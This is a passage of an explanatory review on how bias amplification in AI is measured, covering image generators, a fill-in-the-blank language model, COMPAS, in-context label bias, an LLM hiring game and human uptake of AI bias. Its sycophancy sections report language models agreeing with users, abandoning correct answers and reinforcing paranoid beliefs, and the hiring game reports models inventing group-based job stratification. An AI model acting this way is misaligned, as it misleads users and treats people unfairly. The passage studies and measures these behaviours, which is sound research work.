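Much of this came from a difference between captions and prompts. People who write captions often mention gender when it is unusual for the job. Among training pictures of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a caption that stated the gender, compared with 30% of those showing men. The prompts never mentioned gender, so training pictures whose captions also left it out are a closer match. For engineers, women appeared in 10% of those training pictures and 10% of the generated ones. Amplification looks strong only when the generated pictures are compared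 with all the training pictures of engineers, 25% of which showed women.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts.

| Training captions used | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Those most similar to the prompt, without gender words | 4.35 |

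Using the original training captions as prompts reduced amplification to 0.68 points. That figure is low partly because some captions, such as "female mechanic", specify the gender to show. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a better estimate of what the model itself adds. Both figures are small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

Amplification still depended on the wording of the prompt. After both adjustments in the table, it was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "a portrait photo of". The generator showed mostly men when prompted for a portrait photo of an attorney, but mostly women when prompted for an attorney at work.

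The study explains most of the apparent amplification, but a prompt for an engineer still produces a woman only 10% of the time. In the training data, captions that say "engineer" without mentioning gender usually accompany pictures of men, and the generator has learned this pattern. Whether it amplified a bias depends on whether the baseline is all the training pictures of engineers or only those captioned like the prompt. Girrbach and colleagues have since labelled the perceived gender of almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, an earlier LAION collection. Researchers could use these labels to replace samples of 500 with full counts, but they would still have to choose which captions to count.

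Generators that take no prompt avoid this problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained such generators on celebrity faces and on fashion photographs. The same classifier labelled the generated pictures and real ones held back from training. For the faces, the share of pictures with a given attribute differed between the two sets by an average of only 0.71 percentage points for fairly clear-cut attributes, such as eyeglasses, and 3.25 points for graded ones, such as smiling.

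The larger figure is partly due to the classifier. Many faces are close to its dividing line between smiling and not smiling, so a slight change in expression can change how many of them are classified. Zhang and colleagues averaged the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction, so these figures are upper limits on average amplification. Judging by these figures, generating pictures need not distort the proportions in the training data much. The researchers suspect that guidance, a technique that makes pictures follow a prompt more closely but reduces their variety, also affects bias, though they did not test this.

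### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Companies rarely publish the training data of commercial generators, so recent studies mostly use population statistics or parity as the baseline. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion with US labour statistics for 20 occupations. On average, women's share of the images was lower than their share of the workforce by 27.1 percentage points in version 1.5, 27.6 in 2.1, 31.2 in SDXL and 20.4 in 3 Medium. The gap grew from version 1.5 to SDXL, then fell to its lowest in 3 Medium, the newest version tested.

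Gupta and Brown call this shortfall an "amplification gap", although the images often reverse the real gender majority. For example, women are 92% of US hair stylists but only 31% of the hair stylists SDXL generated. Across the ten occupations the researchers classed as historically female, 57.6% of the pictures showed men.

Commercial generators followed occupational stereotypes more closely in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025). Contreras, who works for the company that makes the test used in the study, gave 13 generators 75 prompts, each describing a person at work without stating gender. For jobs stereotypically held by men, 93.0% of the pictures showed men, compared with 81.1% of US workers in those jobs. For jobs stereotypically held by women, men were 22.5% of the people pictured and 17.0% of workers, and for other jobs they were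 68.3% and 49.8%.

In women's jobs, the generators showed 22.5% men, compared with 17.0% in the workforce, although Contreras writes that they showed fewer men than the workforce. On average, the generators exaggerated men's majorities and slightly reduced women's. This is closer to a general lean towards men than to Contreras's conclusion that generators amplify occupational stereotypes. The two studies used different jobs and prompts, so the fall in the share of men in women's jobs from 57.6% to 22.5% is only weak evidence of change over time.

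The generators differed widely. The last column of the table shows how much further each generator was from an even gender split than the US workforce, averaged over men's and women's jobs.

| Generator | Men, all jobs | Men's jobs | Women's jobs | Other jobs | Change in skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-4 | 46.7% | 96% | 4% | 40% | +43.8% |
| GPT Image 1 | 66.7% | 96% | 16% | 88% | +25.6% |
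| Imagen 4 | 52.0% | 96% | 16% | 44% | +25.6% |
| Nova Canvas | 48.6% | 64% | 37.5% | 44% | −58.5% |

Gen-4 and Nova Canvas both came close to parity overall, but Gen-4 amplified the workforce's skew more than any other generator, and Nova Canvas dampened it the most. Gen-4 showed men in almost all the men's jobs and women in almost all the women's jobs, so its errors cancelled out. GPT Image 1 and Imagen 4 have the same amplification score, although GPT Image 1 showed men twice as often in the other jobs, which the score leaves out. Each generator made only one picture per prompt, so 96% means 24 pictures out of 25, and small differences in the table may be chance.

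Image generators show bias even when the prompt names no occupation. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures from prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced more women than men, and GPT Image 1.5 produced more men than women. More than 96% of the people in each model's pictures appeared White. These prompts have no matching workforce to use as a baseline, but 96% is far above the White share of the US or world population.

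Users can also push a generator past parity. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) reports results for ten pictures per combination of job and prompt. When asked for software engineers, Grok-2 generated no women with an ordinary prompt and ten out of ten with a prompt worded to reduce stereotypes. Measured against parity, the second set is as biased as the first, in the opposite direction.

### One language model, four baselines

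Wang and Russakovsky showed the effect of the baseline by varying only the baseline. They tested FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, on sentences of the form "[he/she] is a new [occupation]", with 32 occupations. Here, T→A amplification measures how much the occupation skews the choice of pronoun. They used the model's probabilities rather than its top choices, so selecting a single pronoun did not contribute to the measured amplification.

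| Baseline | T→A amplification |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of "he" and "she" | +0.137 |
| Equal shares of "he", "she" and "they" | +0.091 |
| Pronouns and occupations in Wikipedia | +0.037 |
| US labour statistics for 2016 | −0.125 |

The choice of baseline can change the sign of the measured bias. Suppose men hold 75% of the jobs in an occupation and a model gives "he" a probability of 63%. The model is 13 points above an even split but 12 points below men's actual share of the jobs.

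Wikipedia was part of the model's training text, so the third row is the closest to a training-data baseline. It is rough because the researchers counted gendered words near an occupation, so "She went to see the doctor" would count as a mention of a female doctor.

FitBERT was biased despite the negative score in the last row. It favoured "he" overall, which amplified the skew in some occupations and reduced it in others, and these effects largely cancelled out in the average.

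### Equal shares and unequal errors

Even with an agreed baseline, a system can show no amplification and still treat groups unequally. Wang and Russakovsky found that COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, showed almost no amplification by race but had a large racial gap in how often it marked people who did not reoffend as high risk.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second reoffend. A tool marks 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second as high risk, so it does not amplify the difference between the groups. In each group, 65% of the people it marks reoffend.

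| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Wrongly marked as high risk | 175 | 105 |
| Share wrongly marked | 35% | 15% |

A defender of the tool can point out that "high risk" means the same thing in both groups, since 65% of people with that label reoffend. A critic can reply that a non-reoffender in group 1 is more than twice as likely to get the label as one in group 2. Measuring amplification does not settle this dispute, because it compares only the totals. Wang and Russakovsky add that a tool that matches its training labels perfectly may perpetuate the bias in past arrest records.

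### Which question each baseline answers

The pictures of engineers from Stable Diffusion, 10% of which showed women, illustrate the choice. The workforce figure comes from Gupta and Brown.

| Baseline | Women | Generator's output, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All training pictures of engineers | 25% | 15 points more skewed |
| Training pictures captioned without gender | 10% | the same |
| US engineers | 16% | 6 points more skewed |
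| Parity | 50% | 40 points towards men |

The training data are the right baseline for measuring how much bias the model adds. Developers need this measurement because collecting better data will not fix a bias that comes from the model. Seshadri and colleagues found that the result depends on which training examples count as the input. Matching the training data also does not justify the model's output if those data were badly skewed.

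Comparing generated pictures with population statistics shows whether the data and the model together represent the world accurately. This matters if people use the pictures to learn who does a job. But the researchers have to choose which population to compare against, and often which job. Gupta and Brown used a figure of 48% women for scientists, a category that ranges from physics, where about 20% are women, to psychology, where about 75% are. The four generators showed women in 1% to 18% of their pictures of scientists. The highest share is far below 48% but close to the figure for physicists.

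Parity tests whether a generator shows groups equally often, regardless of their real proportions. The argument for it is that pictures can influence who seems to belong in a job, so a generator should not repeat an existing imbalance. Parity also needs no outside data. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) applies it to 30 professions, treating any significant departure from a 1:1 ratio as bias. By that standard, a generator would be heavily biased if its images of hair stylists matched the gender ratio in the US workforce. Parity is easier to defend for "a person" than for a job that one gender mostly does. The results for Gen-4 show why parity needs to be checked separately for each job.

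Ground truth is the best baseline when researchers can establish a correct answer for each case, as in the face experiment. A classifier that is always right then has no amplification, so reducing amplification need not conflict with accuracy. Wang and Russakovsky suggest using this baseline for detecting automated social media accounts, since each account is either automated or not, and a detector might be biased against names from certain regions. Ground truth cannot be used for most prompts to an image generator, because a prompt such as "an engineer" has no correct gender.

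## Language models given a skewed prompt or a user's opinion

A user can bias a language model's input by choosing one-sided examples for a prompt or by stating an opinion. Researchers rarely know how biased a model's training data are, but they can choose how biased to make a prompt. Few studies make full use of this control. Most show that a model tends to agree with its user or that it is more biased than people, but neither result shows that the model amplifies the bias in its input.

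### Agreeing with a user and going further

Suppose the evidence for a claim is evenly balanced, and a model given a neutral prompt expresses 50% confidence in it. To test for amplification, researchers could repeat the prompt with users who say they are 60% or 80% sure of the claim, then measure the confidence expressed in each answer. The table shows five hypothetical models.

| User's confidence | Ignores the user | Moves halfway | Agrees exactly | Goes further | Same answer to any believer |
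|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 95% | 75% |

The model that goes further than the user amplifies the user's bias, turning leans of 10 and 30 points into leans of 15 and 45. The model that moves halfway dampens the bias, although a test that recorded only "agrees" or "disagrees" would count it as agreeing. The model in the last column amplifies a weak opinion and dampens a strong one, so a test that used only one strength of opinion could find either amplification or dampening.

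The neutral prompt is needed because a model may give the same answer without seeing the user's opinion. If it expresses 90% confidence after a neutral prompt and 92% to a user who is 80% sure, its answer is more extreme than the user's view, but that view raised its confidence by only two points. The user's message should also contain no new evidence, because responding to good evidence is not a bias.

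### One-sided examples in a prompt

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. A user might paste in four film reviews labelled positive or negative, then add a fifth for the model to label. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zihao Zhao, Eric Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-3, an early large language model, tended to repeat the label that appeared most often in the examples, which they called majority label bias. GPT-3 also favoured labels near the end of the prompt and words that are common in general.

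Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the lean by keeping the examples but replacing the fifth review with something meaningless, such as "N/A". If the model still gives "positive" a probability of 70%, that lean can't come from the review. The method then divides each label's probability by its value for "N/A" and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A real review that scored 60% positive and 40% negative would become 39% positive and 61% negative, so its label would change. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes later versions, including one that replaces "N/A" with random words from the texts being classified.

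A lean towards the more common label can be reasonable. If three of the four examples are positive, the remaining reviews may well be mostly positive too, and calibration would remove this expectation along with the bias. A lean also doesn't show that the answers are more skewed than the examples. To test that, researchers could make 50%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the examples positive, shuffle their order to cancel the model's preference for recent labels, and have it label equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. If 75% of the examples were positive and the model called 90% of the reviews positive, it would have amplified the bias, provided that it called about half of them positive after balanced examples. Researchers would also have to record the probability the model gives each label, since always choosing the more probable label can turn a small lean in the probabilities into a large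 one in the answers.

No one appears to have run this test on a current model in 2025 or 2026. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-3 and may rely more on the content of a review and less on the mix of labels in the prompt.

### A hiring game with invented groups

In the hiring game, the model's input includes the results of its own earlier choices. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, adapted the game from a psychology experiment with people. The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, presented the work at a machine learning conference in July 2026. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, counted 15 models, but the researchers' paper lists 16.

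Each model acts as a hiring consultant for a fictional city whose residents belong to four groups: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it sees one vacancy and one candidate from each group, picks a candidate, and learns whether the hire succeeded. It is told to make as many good hires as possible. The 20 jobs fall into four types, by how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both and janitors low on both, while lawyers rank high only on competence and childcare aides only on warmth. Every candidate has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model is not told this.

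Wu and colleagues measured how strongly each player sorted the groups into different types of job:

Stratification index = 2 − average of H(g)

H(g) is the entropy of group g's hires across the four job types, in bits. It is 2 if the hires are spread evenly, 1 if they are split equally between two types, and 0 if they are all of one type. The index therefore runs from 0, when there is no sorting, to 2, when each group has only one type of job. It measures sorting but not exclusion, so a player who hired a Tufa for every job would not raise it.

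| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each answer | 0.89 |
| Average of the newest models in each family | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, which chance will spread unevenly. The newest models' average score was 1.7 times the human score, and it was about 1.9 times as far above the random-choice score as the human score was. Within each family, newer and larger models stratified more. Claude Sonnet 4's score was over eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku, which must therefore have been close to random. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued.

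To check whether the invented names carried associations of their own, the researchers compared 30 runs for each model and type of prompt. Each group's jobs usually varied between runs about as much as they did between human players. One exception was Claude Sonnet 4 when it answered directly, with a much more consistent pattern (0.30 on an index where lower means more consistent, compared with an average of 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people). Some of its very high score may therefore reflect the names or the fixed order in which the prompt listed the groups.

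### Too little exploration

Wu and colleagues attribute the stratification to too little exploration, meaning that the models repeated what had worked instead of trying alternatives. After a Tufa succeeds as a doctor, hiring another Tufa for a similar job looks safer than trying a group with no record in such work. Because 90% of hires succeed, the models usually keep hiring from whichever group they tried first.

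Results from a harder version of the game fit this explanation. When only 10% of hires succeeded, the first choice usually failed, and GPT-4o's assignments were nearly random. The researchers then used more realistic success rates, which GPT-4o had estimated at 6% to 87% depending on the job. The model's index rose to 0.82, or 0.60 when it reasoned before answering.

Adding more randomness to how the models picked their answers made no significant difference for three of the four models tested, and the fourth still scored 0.91. This suggests that the probabilities themselves had become one-sided.

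The most effective remedy was a bonus for variety, which shrank each time the model hired from the same group for the same type of job. Almost every model's bias score then fell below that of random choice, although Gemini remained biased. Asking the models to be fair worked less well. However, the bonus's success is weak evidence about what caused the bias, because the bonus changes which choices earn the most points. A model that maximised its points would spread the jobs across groups, whatever had made it stratify before.

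Relevant information about individuals also helped. In a version about resettling refugees, giving the models each person's age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape.

Stratifying harmed candidates whose group never got a chance at some jobs. The fictional mayor lost nothing by it, since every group was equally good at every job, and with a 90% success rate there was little to gain from experimenting. An employer who looked only at the success rate would not notice the harm.

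Compared with the groups' true abilities, this bias is new, because there was no difference to amplify. Often there is no chance difference in the feedback to amplify either, because the feedback doesn't compare the groups. A model that has hired only Tufas as doctors has a record of how Tufas perform in that job but none for the other groups, because it never hired them for it.

To test for amplification, researchers could give the models a fixed record, such as nine successes out of ten for Tufas and eight out of ten for Wekis, and ask for each group's probability of success. If a model's estimates differed by more than the 10 percentage points in the record, it would have amplified a difference that could easily be due to chance. Repeating the test with larger and smaller differences would show whether amplification depends on the size of the difference.

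### How far answers move with a user's opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, including flattery, emotional validation and agreement on facts. Most tests of sycophancy do not measure amplification.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three such tests. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The paper calls this regressive sycophancy, and calls changing a wrong answer to a right one progressive sycophancy. The second measures how often a model agrees with an opinion the user has expressed, including cases where it would have agreed anyway. The third scores whether the model's advice protects the user's self-image too much. None of the tests compares the strength of the model's answer with that of the user's view.

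Other studies include a better baseline. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) first asks a model to judge a person's post as an outsider, using five neutral prompts and taking the majority verdict. It then sends the model the same post as if the user had written it, and compares the two judgements. This isolates the effect of talking to the person concerned, but not the effect of how strong the user's opinion is. "Amplifies" in the title means that emotional context increases sycophancy, not that the model's answers go further than the user's opinion. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also compares replies in pairs, and rates the validity of each user's claim so that justified agreement does not count as sycophancy.

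*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) comes closest to a full test of amplification. The researchers wrote 349 claims, such as that daily social media use increases teenagers' anxiety and depression by more than a certain amount. Two language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, generated 32 user messages for each claim, ranging from sceptical to credulous. To estimate how much confidence in the claim each message and each reply expressed, the researchers asked the same two models what bet a person who wrote it would consider fair. A filter removed messages that contained new evidence.

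For each claim, the researchers fitted a straight line:

logit(c) = α + β × logit(v)

Here v is the confidence the user expresses and c is the confidence expressed in the reply. The logit, or log-odds, of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero at 50%, and a move from 95% to 99% is larger on this scale than one from 50% to 55%. The intercept α accounts for the model's confidence in the claim regardless of the user's opinion, and the slope β measures how much the reply changes with that opinion. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100, so a score of 100 means reproduction and anything higher means amplification.

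The next table converts some scores into percentages for a user who is 80% sure of a claim that the model would otherwise rate as 50% likely.

| Score | Confidence in the reply | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | roughly the lowest flagship model, in conversation |
| 28 | 60% | the highest flagship model, in conversation |
| 70 | 73% | the highest flagship model, when given instructions |
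| 100 | 80% | exact reproduction |
| 150 | 89% | an invented case of amplification |

In conversation, developers' flagship models in August 2026 all dampened the user's bias on average, with Claude Fable 5 scoring close to zero and GLM-5.2 scoring highest. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted instead of discussing it, scores rose to between 17 and 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. Users often want a model to follow their instructions, so Botas and colleagues counted only tasks for which an accurate answer clearly mattered.

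These scores depend partly on how the messages are written. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on messages generated by GPT-5.4-mini than on those generated by Gemini 3 Flash, a difference almost as large as the range between flagship models. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and an error of that size could not raise a score of 28 above 100. A few claims might still have slopes above 1 that don't show in the average.

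Sycophancy is not clearly increasing. Early work, summarised in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial increase in sycophancy over time on two of its measures. One measure rated replies on a scale whose midpoint meant neither criticism nor flattery.

### Can a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's beliefs?

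A reply that only partly agrees with a user might still strengthen the user's belief, and this can happen many times in one conversation. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) calls this process bidirectional belief amplification. For example, a chatbot validates a user's suspicion. The user becomes more convinced and states it more strongly, and the chatbot adapts to both the new message and the earlier conversation. The researchers expect the risk to be greatest for people who are isolated or who form firm beliefs on little evidence, as some people with psychosis do.

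The evidence for this proposed framework is limited so far. Two of the researchers report seeing similar patterns in their patients at UK mental health clinics, but they acknowledge that anecdotes can't establish the cause. They also ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a given level of paranoia, while another played a chatbot with one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. The level of paranoia on each side influenced the level on the other.

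Mutual influence does not necessarily make a belief grow, since two people who each move towards the other's position end up somewhere in the middle. The simulated users were also language models, so they may not react as people do, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to be paranoid.

A simple calculation shows what the framework depends on. Suppose a user is 80% sure of a claim to which a chatbot would otherwise give 50%, and the chatbot has a Pander Score of 28, so its first reply expresses 60% confidence. The user might react in either of two ways:

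- The user treats the reply as an independent second opinion and adds its log-odds to their own. Their confidence rises to 86% after one reply, 91% after two and 95% after three.
- The user compromises, moving halfway towards the reply on the log-odds scale. Their confidence falls to 71%, then 64%, then 59%.

A chatbot that dampens the user's bias in every reply can therefore still be part of a loop that amplifies it. The user in the first case mistakenly counts their own opinion twice, since the reply leans towards the claim only because of what they said. Finding out which reaction is more common, and in whom, requires studying people as well as models. Dohnány and colleagues describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative and say it is unclear how common such loops are.

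The psychiatric comparison in the title is also disputed. In a *folie à deux*, a person with psychosis passes a delusion on to someone close to them. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that a chatbot is not psychotic and calls the comparison more figurative than accurate. That is a fair criticism of the name, but it does not settle whether chatbots strengthen some users' false beliefs.

### More biased than people

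Some studies compare models with people and call any larger bias in the models amplification. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, made this comparison for omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing to harm caused by acting. They gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models endorsed inaction more often than the participants did.

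A second study with 490 people replicated this result and found another bias. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so their decisions changed with the wording of the question, while people's did not. This tendency can distort measurements of omission bias. Suppose a model says "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether to act, and 40% of the time when asked whether to do nothing. It chooses inaction in 70% of cases with the first wording, which looks like an omission bias of 20 points above an even split, but in only 40% with the second. The average is 55%, so the omission bias is 5 points, and the preference for "no" accounts for the other 15. Cheung and colleagues could separate the two biases because they varied the wording.

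The preprint had a stronger title, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, but the comparison does not establish amplification. As in Lehr and colleagues' study of biases about faces, the models never received people's answers, and nobody measured the bias in the training data. If a model's training text contained a stronger omission bias than these 285 people showed, the model would have reproduced or even dampened that bias. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models also showed both biases in more naturalistic dilemmas, where the human participants showed neither, so there was no bias in that group to amplify.

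The hiring game has the same limitation. The human score of 0.84 measures how people play, but the models did not learn the game from those players.

Cheung and colleagues also found that the models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. This would count as amplified human altruism if amplification meant any case where models go further than people in the same direction. The difference might instead arise because developers train chatbots to give considerate and cautious answers, which could make them both more generous than people and more reluctant to recommend action. Comparing each model before and after that training would help test this.

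## What happens to people who see biased AI judgements

In several experiments, people who saw an AI's biased answers shifted towards its bias. Researchers often call this amplification because people end up more biased than they were before. But people usually remain less biased than the AI, so if the AI's bias is the input and theirs is the output, the effect is mostly dampening.

### Judging faces alongside the network

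Glickman and Sharot's network had turned a 3-point bias towards "more sad" into a 15-point one. In the last stage of their face experiment, they tested whether the network would influence new participants. Fifty people first judged 150 arrays alone as a baseline, then judged 300 more in six blocks. On each of these later trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer for two seconds, and could then change theirs.

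Participants changed 32.7% of their answers when the network disagreed with them and 0.3% when it agreed. In a supplementary experiment, people who saw nobody else's answer changed about 4%. These changes show that people took advice, but not that their own judgement had shifted. To test for a shift, the researchers looked at the first answer on each trial, which people gave before seeing the network's answer to that array, so any influence on it had to come from earlier trials.

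The share of people's first answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% at baseline to 56.3% when they saw the network's judgements. Over that period it grew from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last, a final bias of about 11 points, or three-quarters of the network's. The bias was still growing when the experiment ended, so it is unclear whether people would eventually have matched the network.

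Another 50 people saw human answers instead, from the participants who had trained on other people's judgements. This group answered "more sad" 50.6% of the time at baseline and 51.5% afterwards. The rise was not significant, and the rate did not grow from block to block.

### Swapping the labels

The network might have had more influence because of its answers or because people knew they came from an AI. To separate these explanations, Glickman and Sharot misled two more groups of 50 about the source of the answers.

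| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" first answers (points) | Answers changed after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 | 32.7% |
| Network | Another person | 3.9 | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 31.8% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 | 11.3% |

Whether people changed an answer immediately depended more on who they thought their partner was than on who had actually answered. When they thought it was an AI, they changed their answer in about a third of disagreements, whether the answers came from the network or from humans. The actual source had a larger effect on their later judgements, with the network's answers raising the "more sad" rate by about 5 points on average and human answers by less than 2. Believing the partner was an AI did not significantly change the average rise, but it made the bias grow faster over the six blocks.

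People can therefore pick up a network's bias while believing that the network is a person. The experiment does not show which feature of the network's answers was responsible. The network's answers leaned further towards "more sad" than the human answers did (65% against 55%), and they were probably more consistent, since they came from one network rather than 50 people. Glickman and Sharot suggest that consistency makes a bias easier to learn. To test this, researchers could show people human answers that were also 65% "more sad".

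### Estimating moving dots

A second experiment used algorithms that the researchers had programmed to be biased. It therefore tests how people respond to biased advice, but not whether AI amplifies bias.

The 120 participants saw each set of dots for one second, then estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They did 30 trials alone, then 30 with each of three algorithms, in varying order. The accurate algorithm always gave the correct percentage. The biased one's answers were 25 points too high on average. The noisy one made errors of about the same size, but in both directions.

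Participants gave their own estimate, then decided how much weight it and the algorithm's estimate should each have in a joint answer. They saw the algorithm's estimate only after setting the weights, so they could not copy it and had to rely on their general opinion of the algorithm. If someone answered 53% and gave that estimate a weight of 40%, and the algorithm answered 73%, the joint answer was 0.4 × 53 + 0.6 × 73 = 65%.

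Glickman and Sharot measured people's own estimates in two ways:

Bias = Σ (response − true percentage) / n

Error = Σ |response − true percentage| / n

Here n is the number of trials, and the vertical bars mean the sign is ignored. Someone who is 10 points too high on one trial and 10 too low on the next has a bias of 0 and an error of 10. The bias that an algorithm induced is the bias with the algorithm minus the baseline bias. The improvement in accuracy is the baseline error minus the error with the algorithm.

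| Condition | Algorithm's bias | Algorithm's error | People's bias | People's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | | | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| Accurate algorithm | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 13.5 |
| Biased algorithm | 25 | 25 | 2.7 | 14.7 |
| Noisy algorithm | about 0 | 25 | 1.2 | 14.4 |

The biased algorithm induced a bias of about 2 points, and the other two induced no statistically significant bias. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their induced bias averaged 5 points and grew by about 1 point per block, which implies roughly 7 points in the last block. On average, people took on between 8% and 20% of the algorithm's bias, a much smaller share than in the face experiment, possibly because an estimate 25 points too high is often visibly wrong, while it is hard to be sure that an array of faces is not sad.

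The biased algorithm did not increase people's average error. Their estimates were already off by about 15 points, some too high and some too low, so a 2-point shift made some errors larger and others smaller. Such a shift hardly matters for one person's estimate, but it matters more when someone averages the estimates of many people who use the same algorithm, because averaging does not remove a bias they share.

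When people used the accurate algorithm, their error fell by 1.6 points in the main experiment and by 3.6 points in a follow-up in which another 50 people used only that algorithm. This improvement is unsurprising, because the algorithm effectively told people the right answer after every trial. Some of the improvement in the follow-up may also have come from practice, since no comparison group practised without the algorithm. But practice alone would not explain why people in the main experiment improved more with the accurate algorithm than with either of the others.

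### Did people notice the influence?

At the end of the main dots experiment, participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced them, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). They rated the accurate algorithm about one point higher than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot calculated that the two had influenced people equally, and concluded that people underestimated the biased algorithm's influence.

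That calculation is debatable, since it compares a change in bias with a change in error. One version divides the induced bias by the baseline bias, which averaged only 0.6 points, and dividing by numbers close to zero gives unstable results. The other version standardises each person's results across the three algorithms, which removes the absolute size of the effects. Participants may also have based their influence ratings on the weight they gave each algorithm in the joint answers. A simpler comparison supports the conclusion better. People's ratings of how much the biased and noisy algorithms influenced them did not differ significantly, although only the biased one had shifted their estimates.

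### Pictures of financial managers

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. On each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six real people (one man and one woman from each of three groups, White, Asian and Black) and chose the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Half of the 100 participants then viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, over another 100 trials. The other half viewed abstract fractal patterns. Everyone then repeated the first task.

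People who had viewed the generated pictures chose White men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In the control group, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between these changes was significant (P = 0.02), but its 95% confidence interval ran from 1 to 13 points, so the effect could be very small or quite large. Glickman and Sharot obtained a similar result in a follow-up with a slightly different task.

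The fractals make it unlikely that repeating the task caused the shift, but they do not show that the skew in the pictures was necessary, because the control group saw no financial managers. A better comparison would be generated pictures of financial managers in the same proportions as the workforce. The researchers also told participants that the pictures showed financial managers and asked them about financial managers straight afterwards. Some people may have treated the pictures as a hint about the expected answer, without changing their own view of who does the job.

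Seeing skewed pictures can shift people's judgements in the opposite direction. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) reports that raters gave AI-generated faces an average of 5.75 for attractiveness on a 7-point scale, compared with 2.99 for photographs of real people. Participants who had seen generated faces then evaluated the same real job candidates less favourably than participants who had seen real faces, probably because the generated faces raised their standard of comparison.

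### Advice that reinforces or reverses a stereotype

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI advice could also weaken a bias. In four experiments, 782 people looked at the faces of young White men and women and picked the traits that best fitted their first impressions. Earlier raters had scored each of the 48 traits by how strongly they associated it with female or male stereotypes. A participant's bias was the average score of the traits they chose for men, minus the average for women.

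Participants judged 24 faces without help, then another 24 with recommendations they believed came from an AI analysing the faces. The researchers had actually chosen the traits in advance. In the first two experiments, the recommendations were two highlighted traits out of six on the screen. In the other two experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote short character descriptions based on three traits the researchers supplied.

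Every group started with a stereotypical bias. Advice that matched the stereotypes increased it in all four experiments, while advice that contradicted them reversed it, so that people chose more "male" traits for women than for men. Neutral descriptions removed the bias in the third experiment but not in the fourth, where GPT-3.5 did not have to use the supplied traits word for word and participants chose the neutral traits less often.

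Allan and colleagues also divided people's bias during the advice phase by the bias in the advice. In the second experiment, the result was 46% for stereotypical advice and 29% for advice against the stereotypes, and they conclude that reinforcing a stereotype is easier than challenging it. But the measure doesn't account for the stereotypical bias people began with. Suppose stereotypical advice has a bias of 1 and the opposite advice has a bias of −1, and people start at 0.14 and always move 37.5% of the way towards the advice. They end at 0.46 after stereotypical advice and at −0.29 after the opposite advice. Dividing by the bias in the advice gives the reported 46% and 29%, even though both kinds of advice are equally persuasive in this example.

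How often people followed the recommendations is somewhat better evidence of resistance, but only for men's faces. Participants followed advice about men less often when it contradicted the stereotype. For women's faces, whether the advice contradicted the stereotype made no difference.

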